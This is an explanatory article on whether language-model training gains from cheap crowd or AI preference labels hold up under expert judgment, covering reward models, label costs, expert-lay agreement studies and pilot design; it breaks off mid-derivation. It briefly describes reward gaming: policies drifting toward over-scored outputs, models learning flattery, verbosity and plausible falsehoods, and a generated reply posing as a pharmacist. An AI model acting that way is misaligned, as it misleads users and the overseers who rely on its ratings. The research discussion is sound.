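# When training gains from cheap human or AI feedback survive expert checking

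## What cheap feedback is and what it means for a gain to hold up

Developers of language models rely on judgments of answer quality for much of the later part of training. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these labels to train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Cheap feedback means such judgments from paid non-experts (crowd labels) or from another AI model (AI labels). An expert is a person with professional training or a record of practice in the subject of the answer, such as a physician for a question about drug doses or a tax lawyer for a question about trusts. Experts are scarce and charge more, so researchers have often trained on cheap feedback and then used more cheap feedback to measure the result. An improvement measured this way may be real, or it may disappear when an expert reads the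 answers.

### How a preference label changes a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that stage it continues text rather than answering questions, so developers usually fine-tune it on answers that people have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the fine-tuned model and has people compare answers instead of writing them. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives this as a core reason that comparisons work so well.

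The basic unit of cheap feedback is the preference label, which records which of two outputs for the same prompt a rater judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more courteous. The label records this choice but not which of those qualities led the rater to make it.

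Trainers then fit a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to give any output a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produces a single number. The standard way to fit it comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Each output gets a strength of e^r, where r is its score, and the probability that output A beats output B is A's share of their combined strength:

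P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.2 and the Zuma answer at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks Ramaphosa is σ(1), or 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks Ramaphosa and 1.31 if the rater picks Zuma. Each label moves the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the other choice. That probability is 0.27 for a Ramaphosa label and 0.73 for a Zuma label, so the Zuma label moves the gap almost three times as far. Over many labels, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the share of raters who choose each answer. It settles near 1 if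 73 of every 100 raters choose Ramaphosa and near −1 if 73 choose Zuma, regardless of who is actually president. Adding 5 to both scores changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

In the last step the score becomes a target. The language model (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of posts from the forum site Reddit and trained models on them in this way. They subtracted a penalty from each score:

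reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π is the probability of that output under the policy, π_start is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an output that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model loses 0.23 points, which a higher score from the reward model has to offset. The penalty keeps the policy from producing only one kind of answer. It also keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

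That second purpose matters a good deal for cheap labels. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model can be accurate on average and still score some outputs far too high, and a policy that maximizes the score will drift toward those outputs. Over-optimization is training so far on an imperfect reward that the reward rises while true quality falls. The penalty limits this drift but does not correct the scores. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model, does not solve the problem either. Its derivation uses the same Bradley–Terry assumption and the same penalty, so mistakes in the labels still reach the policy.

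### Where labels come from and why their prices differ

The price of a crowd label is mostly the worker's wage multiplied by reading time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in TikTok comments, paid crowd workers £9 an hour and reports $0.083 per label, which pays for about 25 seconds of work. Comparing two long answers takes longer and usually involves a vendor. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at roughly $1 as of 2026, and sometimes above $10. Unusable work raises the price further. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), whose annotators decided whether "they" meant one person or several, crowd work had a nominal cost of $40.98 per 100 examples but cost $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because the researchers paid every worker and kept only some of the answers.

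For AI labels, developers pay for computation. Training on these labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it differs from RLHF only in who compares the outputs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes one version. An AI judge, meaning a language model that compares or scores outputs, receives instructions, the source text and two candidate outputs. The researchers convert the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as its next token into a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first output and 0.4 for the second. Because the judge tends to favor one position, they repeat this with the candidates in reverse order and average the results. They then fit a reward model to the soft labels and use it to train the policy, as in RLHF. In another version, the judge scores each new output from 1 to 10 during training, so no reward model is needed.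 Many developers now also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output.

Lee and colleagues estimated that their AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and Lambert puts the price of an AI label below one cent. The price depends heavily on the model and on how much text it processes per label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) allows 10,000 tokens per example and estimates a cost of about $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and $0.36 with an expensive commercial one. The commercial price is not far below the £0.41 cost of three crowd annotations of the same example. These were sentiment labels rather than preference labels, but the same calculation applies to any AI judge that reasons at length before it answers.

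Expert labels cost more because few people can supply them and those people have other work, which better tools do not change. The sentiment study needed several hours of expert time just to refine existing labels, and it describes large-scale expert annotation as hard to organize. Lambert reports that buyers of labels in mathematical reasoning and programming have to book the work weeks ahead.

The sources also differ in the mistakes they make. A random error is independent of other raters' errors, as when a tired worker clicks the wrong button, and averaging over more labels reduces its effect. A shared error is one that most cheap raters make on the same items, so averaging does not remove it. In the Bradley–Terry model, random errors shrink the gap between two scores but leave the better output ahead. Shared errors can reverse the order, and more labels then only reinforce the wrong ranking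 in the reward model.

Some statistical treatments allow for unequal raters by multiplying the quality gap between two outputs by a reliability number for each rater. Liu and colleagues describe this approach and note that one weakness is that the same rater may be reliable on some prompts and unreliable on others. The formula describes careless raters well, but it cannot describe a crowd that is sincerely and consistently mistaken, because with any positive reliability, however small, the better output still wins more than half the time.

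Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The rule makes sense for AI labels because one model produces the whole dataset, so a bias such as favoring the first position recurs throughout. The claim about human labels is less secure. It is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, and "low bias" is hard to accept for a question that most laypeople get wrong, since crowd raters who lack the same training can make the same error.

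### Four tests of a gain

Reports of a training gain usually give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to another's. A win rate means little unless the reader knows who the raters were and what they could notice. A gain can hold up in four senses, listed here from weakest to strongest.

New raters from the same pool provide the weakest check. Researchers ask held-out labelers, who produced none of the training labels, to compare outputs of the old and new models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this check on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. A pass shows that the model has not merely adapted to the tastes of the people who trained it. But the check does not catch errors that both groups share. The new raters come from the same vendors and have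 similar backgrounds, so they will probably miss whatever the first group missed.

Benchmarks with checkable answers don't depend on a rater's taste. A sum is right or wrong, a program passes its tests or fails them, and a confident tone doesn't raise the score. If a model improves on such questions, or at least gets no worse while its win rate rises, then the raters were not favoring polish at the expense of accuracy on that material. But most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that question answering and classification made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A legal memo can be badly wrong in ways that no multiple-choice bar exam would reveal. A model can also get much better at writing letters without improving at arithmetic, so a flat arithmetic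 score is not evidence against that gain.

Blind comparison by experts directly tests the kind of output at issue, because people qualified in the subject compare answers without knowing which model wrote which. If the cheaply trained model beats the version it started from, the experts consider the gain real. Finding out whether cheap labels did as well as expensive ones requires a second model with the same training on expert labels, which few projects can afford. Experts also disagree among themselves, so their verdicts should be read against expert–expert agreement, the share of items on which two experts give the same label. Where that share is 70%, no cheap rater can fairly be expected to match a given expert 95% of the time. A model that passes may still have problems, because expert studies are small and can miss rare errors. Experts can also be swayed by good prose, and they judge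 a text without seeing what its reader does next.

Only results in use can settle that last point. Examples are that the patient took the right dose, the code ran for a year without an incident, or the client's appeal succeeded. The labels were a substitute for these outcomes, so a gain that appears in them needs no further defense for those users and that period. But such evidence arrives late, and other causes are hard to rule out. Product statistics can also be mistaken for results when they are just more cheap feedback. A user's thumbs-up shows that a non-expert liked the answer, so it belongs with the weakest test even when millions of users give one.

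### What non-experts may miss, and what they may not

Raters who give cheap feedback may reward length, fluency and confidence where an expert would see errors. A rater who cannot check a claim still has to choose, and can only go by surface qualities. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and flattery of the user among the known biases of preference data, which the policy picks up through the reward model. In early work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues report that a previous project had produced summaries that its paid labelers rated highly but its researchers rated fairly low. In their own results, differences in length explained about a third of their larger model's gain from human feedback over supervised training alone. The problem could be much worse for a diagnosis or a proof than for summaries of forum posts, which every reader can compare with the source text.

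The opposing claim is that non-experts can judge many tasks as well as experts can. For example, anyone can check a newspaper to see which answer about South Africa is right. In the Reddit study, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, with overlapping margins of error. On that evidence, a paid labeler could stand in for a researcher as well as another researcher could. After a correction for length, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, so length bias did not account for the whole gain.

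Conditions in that study favored the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues kept only forums that the general public could follow, trained their labelers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. The researchers were also not experts in the subject of the posts. One post asks for advice about a first date at the beach, a subject that probably has no experts. Still, the earlier project also used paid labelers and Reddit summaries, and its labelers and researchers disagreed. Both the worry and the opposing claim therefore have real examples behind them, and a person choosing a source of labels needs to know in advance which tasks non-experts will judge as experts would.

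## Judging from the task whether non-experts will rank as experts do

The most direct evidence comes from studies that gave experts and non-experts the same headlines, forum summaries, news stories or literary prose to judge. Other studies compared AI judges with trained people on creative writing and professional documents. How hard a subject seems does not reliably predict whether the judges will agree. Laypeople came close to professional fact-checkers on a task that seems to require research, but they disagreed with trained writers about short passages that anyone can read in two minutes.

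### Short texts and forum summaries

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, made an early comparison of expert labels with labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small tasks for small payments. They chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and collected ten worker labels for each item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82. Workers rated the emotions in headlines, scored the similarity of word pairs, judged whether one sentence followed from another, put two events in order, and picked the right sense of "president" in a paragraph.

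The emotion task gives the fullest comparison, because six experts had rated the same 100 headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Snow and colleagues correlated each rater's scores with the average of five experts. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the six emotions, the average correlation was 0.58 for a single expert and 0.42 for a single non-expert worker. Averaging the scores of four workers raised the correlation to 0.59, and averaging ten raised it to 0.67. Two workers were enough to match one expert on anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. On fear, even ten workers (0.69) fell just short of one expert (0.71).

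Results on the other tasks were similar. A vote among ten workers was right on 89.7% of the sentence pairs, where experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96%. For the word "president", the vote matched the expert label in all but one of 177 cases. In that case, nine of the ten workers voted against the expert label, which had wrongly marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

Much of this success comes from averaging out random errors. Snow and colleagues got a little more from the same labels by weighting the votes. In the simplest version of the method, a worker who is right with probability a on items with known answers gets a vote of

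weight = log[a / (1 − a)]

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, and one who guesses gets 0. A fuller version of this rule raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 3 on the ordering of events.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict a headline's emotions from its words and tested it against expert ratings of 900 other headlines. Training on one expert's labels gave an average correlation of 0.12, while training on one crowd label per headline gave 0.14, and ten gave 0.19. Snow and colleagues suspected that one expert's habits affected a whole training set, whereas even a single set of crowd labels mixed the habits of several people. The gain from cheap labels held up against expert judgment, although the program was weak and only counted words. The experts were also only the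 annotators of the original dataset, and no profession qualifies a person to say how sad a headline is.

Comparing two summaries is harder for a rater. In the Reddit project, labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, but Stiennon and colleagues put a lot of work into training and screening them. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and drafted instructions after discussing the disagreements. During paid training, new labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. The researchers drew 10% to 20% of each person's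 questions from a shared pool to track agreement, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

That result therefore came from people whom the researchers had selected and taught to agree with them. Someone buying anonymous labels can't count on the same result. The selection may also explain why labelers and researchers disagreed in the earlier summary project.

Combining labels from several people also raised agreement with the researchers. On the subset with enough repeated labels, a majority of three labelers matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeler. On summaries from a smaller model, groups of at least three agreed with a researcher 84% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Part of the disagreement among the researchers was also noise, because they agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

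Agreement fell as the summaries improved. Two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs from the larger supervised model but 60% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, with a margin of about 6 points. Researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest, which compared two outputs of the same feedback-trained model. The summaries date from 2020, and no later study discussed here repeats the comparison with current models. If the pattern has continued, both labelers and experts will agree less often than these did when they compare two good modern summaries.

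### News that laypeople could not look up

Unlike a summary, which a reader can check against the post, a headline has to be checked against outside evidence. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, took 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online. The cheap raters were 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk, who each saw only the headline and opening lines of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds on each rating. Both groups answered seven questions about accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into a single score. The researchers also balanced the crowds between Democrats and Republicans.

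The three fact-checkers all gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49% of the articles, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62. When lay raters could see the publisher's web address, the average of eight lay ratings correlated at 0.58 with the average fact-checker score. The difference between 0.58 and 0.62 could be due to chance. With 22 lay ratings, the correlation was 0.66.

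That looks as if the crowd had overtaken the professionals, but the comparison favors the crowd. The 0.62 compares one fact-checker with another, while the 0.66 compares the crowd with the average of three, which contains less random error. A fairer benchmark is a fourth fact-checker who correlates with each of the others at ρ. That person's expected correlation with their average is

r = 3ρ / √(3 + 6ρ)

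With ρ at 0.62, r is 0.72. By this measure, 22 laypeople did somewhat worse than one more professional would have. That is still good for people who could not look anything up. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article. The emotion study does not have this problem, because Snow and colleagues compared workers and experts with the same kind of average.

People who use the labels mainly need the crowd to separate true articles from the rest. Given one true article and one that was not, crowds of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time when they saw the publisher and 83% when they didn't. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for the others. Allen and colleagues warn that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Choosing raters who knew more about politics, or who did better on a test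 of reflective thinking, roughly halved the number needed for the crowd to correlate with the fact-checkers as well as they correlated with each other, but made no significant difference to crowds of 26.

Facebook did not disclose how it had selected the articles, so they may have been easier than its usual material. Allen and colleagues also removed articles whose headline and opening lines made no factual claim. A more important limit for training is that raters who cannot do research have to go by plausibility, which works as long as false headlines tend to look false. A language model trained on such ratings would learn to write plausible headlines whether or not they were true, and plausibility would no longer help raters identify the false ones. Agreement between non-experts and experts on a fixed set of articles cannot rule this out.

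### Prose that trained readers judge differently

Literary prose seems like a better task for laypeople, because everything a reader needs is on the page. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) creative writing programs imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers saw pairs of unlabeled passages, one human and one AI, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. In total, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online made 10,920 judgments.

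The researchers made the AI passages in two ways. In one condition they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers, with examples. In the other they fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors. They present the results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one, so it equals the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. An odds ratio of R therefore corresponds to an AI win rate of √R / (1 + √R). This formula reproduces the win rates that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for the fine-tuned model and gives approximate ones for the prompted models.

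| AI passages and question | AI win rate among MFA-trained readers | AI win rate among general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 70% |

The two groups disagreed about prompted models, whose prose general readers judged better and trained readers judged worse. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose, though general readers did so by a wider margin. A developer who had relied on general readers would therefore have drawn a conclusion about the prompted models that trained readers rejected.

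In the first case, adding more general readers would not have helped. They agreed little with one another, with a kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.08 on quality in the prompted condition, against 0.41 for the trained readers. Low agreement can come from random error, which averaging reduces, but these readers also leaned toward the AI text on average. If each chose it independently with a probability of 57%, a majority of 101 readers would choose it about 92% of the time. Averaging would therefore have moved them further from the experts, whereas in the news study it brought laypeople closer.

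Part of the difference came from habits typical of AI prose. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high detector score, but general readers were not. Stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, explained only about 16% of the trained readers' tendency to reject these passages.

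The general readers were not obviously wrong. The trained readers had also written the human passages, although they never judged their own, and people from similar programs may share a taste. A publisher of popular fiction could reasonably prefer the verdict of 516 ordinary readers, but a developer who claims expert-level writing could not. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the experiment's results show that the gap between the groups can change with the model, so findings about one model's prose should be checked again before they are applied to another's.

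AI judges also had trouble with creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers first removed outputs with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes only pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

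Fourteen language models acting as judges picked the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Four conventional reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7%. Reward models reach up to 95% on a benchmark of safety, factual and instruction-following problems, and the researchers conclude from this contrast that such models learn mainly to detect errors. The figures are consistent with that view, since the models did little better than chance once errors were removed.

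One reward model that writes out its reasoning before it decides reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* gives the 81.8% in its summary as the result for this whole type of model, but the other two models of the type scored between 50% and 63%. So an AI judge can do well at the task, but reasoning alone does not ensure a good result. The individual figures may also be unreliable, because two different reward models have identical English results in seven of eight genres. The judges were models from 2025. The study had no lay readers, so it cannot show whether untrained people would have done better.

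### Professional documents and community replies

Professional work combines facts, which may take a long time to check, with presentation. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to turn their own work into tasks. The tasks require products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files, and take a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked unlabeled human and AI deliverables for 220 of the tasks, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

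OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate these comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, a small gap given how much longer the experts took. Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues call the grader experimental, do not consider it a full substitute for experts, and report no automated grades for some tasks because of its limitations. The 66% average also does not show whether the grader misjudges minor things like fonts or serious ones like tax calculations.

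The experts' stated reasons suggest that a layperson could make some of the same judgments. When experts preferred the human deliverable, it was usually because the AI had not fully followed the instructions. Some AI systems failed to provide a promised file, which a layperson could notice. The AI systems also lost some comparisons because of wrong calculations and invented data, which are harder to see. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so raters who noticed only appearance might have ranked the two differently from raters who checked the numbers. GDPval had no lay raters, so this remains a guess.

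AI judges agreed more closely with experts in a recent study of online communities. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, trained small language models to reply like members of particular groups, including support communities for people with eating disorders and Russian-language communities that document a conflict. For 200 posts, three experts on each community compared a generated reply with a real one for relevance and authenticity. Three inexpensive commercial models judged the same pairs, three times each. Their combined verdict matched the expert majority on 78% of the items. The experts agreed moderately with one another, scoring 0.46 on a scale similar to kappa.

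This result suggests that AI judges can assess style in some cases, even though they were close to guessing on WritingPreferenceBench. In the community study, a person wrote one reply and a small model wrote the other, and the small models could be repetitive or miss the point. In WritingPreferenceBench, strong models wrote both texts, and a filter removed the obvious failures. AI judges may be able to tell when one text is plainly worse, but not when the two differ in craft.

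### Five candidate features

These cases suggest five features of a task that might make cheap raters agree with experts: quality is visible in the output itself, raters have any source they need for checking, checking is quick, experts agree among themselves, and a rare but serious error does not decide which output is better. The table compares each case against these features, though the entries on visibility, speed and serious errors are partly judgment calls.

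| Task and cheap raters | Quality visible | Source supplied | Quick to check | Agreement among experts | Rare error can decide | Cheap raters near experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in headlines, crowd | Yes | None needed | Yes | Correlation 0.46 to 0.71 | No | Yes when averaged, except for fear |
| Reddit summaries, labelers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 73% | No | Yes with close supervision; no in an earlier project |
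| News accuracy, crowd | No | No | No | Correlation 0.62 | Yes | Nearly, when averaged |
| Literary prose, general readers | Yes | None needed for quality | Yes | Kappa 0.41 to 0.67 | No | No for prompted AI; same direction after fine-tuning |
| Creative writing, AI judges | Yes | None needed | Yes | Two of three, by selection | No | Mostly no |
| Professional documents, AI grader | Partly | Yes | No | 71% | Yes | Nearly |
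| Community replies, AI judges | Partly | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | Not for the qualities judged | Yes |

None of the features separates the successes from the failures. Visible quality fits the results for headline emotions and summaries, but not those for news or prose. The news study goes against it because a headline does not show whether it is true. The prose study does too, because general readers had the whole passage in front of them and still disagreed with the trained readers. Anyone can see a cliché, but a reader who doesn't mind clichés will not count it as a fault. Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest to testing this feature. Their fine-tuning left fewer of the typical faults in the passages, and the two groups' judgments moved closer together. But it also changed much else about the passages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of visibility.

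A supplied source helped in the summary task, where raters could compare each summary with the post. The news crowd did well without a source, so one is not essential. Having all the relevant material is not enough either, since readers judging the quality of prose needed no source and still differed from experts. Allen and colleagues showed a random half of their raters the publisher's address, which raised the correlation with the fact-checkers by only 0.03 to 0.06, a difference that was statistically reliable only for crowds of 24 or more. But the address is only a hint about reliability, and they did not test the effect of having laypeople read the full article or do their own research, so the value of a proper source is an inference.

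The time a comparison takes is also a poor guide to whether non-experts will rank as experts do. General readers could read a 450-word passage quickly, yet they disagreed with experts most sharply on that task. Professional deliverables took over an hour to compare, yet the automated grader came within five points of the experts. The grader's result is little evidence about human raters, because a program does not tire over a long document as a person paid by the item does. None of these studies gave one group of raters more time than another, so the effect of speed on human raters is also an inference.

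When experts agree, cheap raters have a clearer answer to find, and the news crowd did much better on articles with unanimous verdicts. But agreement also makes a single expert harder to match. Fear was the emotion on which the experts agreed most, and the only one on which even ten workers did not match a single expert. On political news, the fact-checkers agreed less (0.56) than on other news (0.69), and the crowd compared better with them, although its correlation with them was about the same for both. A crowd can therefore match experts either because it rates well or because the experts disagree with one another. These results come from sorting existing items by expert agreement, not from an experiment that varied it.

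Rare serious errors are the least tested of the five, and ordinary agreement rates barely reflect them. Suppose cheap raters agree with experts on 77% of comparisons, and in a new task 2% of comparisons are decided by a dangerous mistake that only an expert would notice. If cheap raters choose the dangerous answer every time and agree with experts as often as before on the rest, their agreement falls to about 75.5%. In the Reddit project, a drop of that size would have been within the margin of error. None of the studies planted such errors and counted how many each group caught, so the belief that they matter is based on reasoning, not measurement.

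### Missing information and different standards

The human comparisons fit better with a distinction that the list leaves out, between groups that differ in what they know and groups that differ in what they want. Laypeople and fact-checkers both want a headline to be true. Laypeople have less information, but their errors partly cancel when many of them answer. Trained writers and general readers have the same information about a passage but want different things from it. Averaging many general readers' answers therefore measures their own preferences more precisely, but doesn't show what trained writers would prefer.

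The earlier summary project is harder to classify. Its labelers had the posts, and its researchers presumably wanted accurate summaries too. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the disagreement by training labelers on the researchers' own choices, which taught them the researchers' standard. This suggests that a difference in standards can be overcome if experts can explain what they are looking for. It also means that a task's features alone cannot predict whether non-experts will rank as experts do, since labelers agreed more closely with researchers in the later project even though both used the same kind of posts. The distinction comes from comparing a few studies after the fact, and none of them was designed to test it.

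The most important gap is in medicine, where none of these studies had clinicians and lay readers rate the same answers. In the work on eating-disorder communities, experts judged whether replies were relevant and sounded authentic, not whether their advice was safe. One exchange there concerned semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that some people were buying from pharmacies that mix their own versions. A real reply, from a person who mentions having taken the Hippocratic Oath, warns that nobody can guarantee the safety of those versions. A generated reply begins with a claim to be a pharmacist. Both appear to come from professionals, and a lay reader cannot tell from the text that the pharmacist is invented.

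Judged on the five features, non-experts seem unlikely to rank medical advice as experts do. The facts needed to judge an answer are mostly not in it, checking takes time and training, and one wrong dose can outweigh a page of sound advice. Patients and physicians do share a standard, since both want the treatment to work. The news study also shows that a crowd can sometimes judge well despite missing information. But a layperson's sense of what is plausible probably helps more with a headline than with a dose, about which many people may have the same wrong idea. Until a study has both groups rate the same answers, a developer should treat lay preferences between medical answers as evidence of clarity and tone, and leave accuracy to clinicians or a rubric they have written.

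The same reasoning can be applied separately to each part of a mixed task. In a summary of a contract, a patient layperson with the contract at hand can check names, dates and sums. It takes a lawyer to judge whether the summary omits a clause that exposes the client to a lawsuit, because a reader has to know that the clause matters to recognize its omission as an error. Cheap labels are a reasonable first choice for the names, dates and sums. For the missing clause, judging by the task's features, it is better to pay a lawyer unless a trial with both kinds of rater shows otherwise.

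## Measuring agreement with experts before buying labels

In a pilot, experts and cheap raters label the same small set of outputs, and the developer compares how often cheap raters agree with experts with how often experts agree with each other. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, recommend a pilot before any large use of an AI judge, because a pilot exposes faulty instructions while they are still easy to change. They also criticize the habit of treating a judge as validated because it did well in an earlier study on a different task.

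### Running the pilot

The prompts should be a random sample of those the finished model will face, and the outputs should come from the model that the labels will train. In the Reddit project, raters agreed less as the summaries improved, so a pilot on older, weaker outputs could overstate how well cheap raters will do. Chehbouni and colleagues advise adding some hard cases, such as items on which annotators have disagreed before. The developer can also plant a few serious errors, such as a wrong dose, and count how many each group catches. The developer should tally these extra items separately so that they don't distort the agreement rate for ordinary prompts.

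At least two experts should label every item. With only one, the developer has no expert–expert agreement as a benchmark and can't tell a cheap rater's mistake from an expert's quirk. Experts may also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the percentages reported for this test are multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been tiny, and a one-point change is milder than reversing a choice between two answers. Still, it costs little to have each expert relabel about 20 items a few weeks later.

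Several cheap raters should label the same items with the pay, instructions and time planned for the full job. Nobody should know which model wrote which output or how others voted, and each person should see the two outputs in random order.

An AI judge should see every pair twice, once in each order. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested three AI judges and found that swapping the order reversed their choices on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's output format, its answers matched the originals on just 47.2% of 500 items. The pilot should therefore use the exact prompt and output format planned for the full job. A developer who drops the pairs on which a judge contradicts itself should report how many were dropped, because the remaining pairs are probably easier.

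The developer should store each rater's labels separately instead of keeping only a majority vote. Jha also tried to compare groups of raters on two other public datasets but couldn't, because PRISM has only one rater per conversation and HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores. Separate labels also let the developer fairly compare the agreement between one cheap rater and one expert with the agreement between two experts. A comparison with an average would favor the cheap raters, as in the news study.

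When agreement is near 70%, a pilot with 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and one with 400 pairs has a margin of about 4.5. A pilot of 100 can show that cheap raters are far below experts, but it is too small to distinguish 70% from 73%. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, since it is tempting to accept whatever gap turns up.

### Correcting for chance

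Two raters who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater picks each option. The table shows two hypothetical pilots, each with 100 pairs of outputs from an old and a new model.

| | Evenly matched models | New model usually preferred |
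|---|---|---|
| Both raters prefer the new model | 35 | 65 |
| Expert prefers new, cheap rater prefers old | 15 | 15 |
| Expert prefers old, cheap rater prefers new | 15 | 15 |
| Both raters prefer the old model | 35 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

When the models are evenly matched, each rater picks the new one half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If each rater instead picks the new model 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the raters agree only about that often, the cheap rater's labels are almost no help in predicting which particular outputs the expert prefers. A rater who always picked the new model without reading would agree with the expert 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

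Kappa also depends on how the developer codes the choices. After shuffling, raters pick "left" and "right" about equally often, so a kappa based on position would be about 0.40 in both pilots and would hide the problem that coding by model reveals. Coding the choices as "longer" and "shorter" also helps, since two raters may agree mainly because both like long answers.

### From agreement to accuracy

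Under strong assumptions, agreement rates also imply how often each rater is right. Suppose every pair has one better output, two experts agree on 73% of pairs, and a cheap rater agrees with an expert on 70%. Assume too that errors are independent and symmetric, which means that they are equally likely whichever output is better. If an expert is right with probability p, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

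p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

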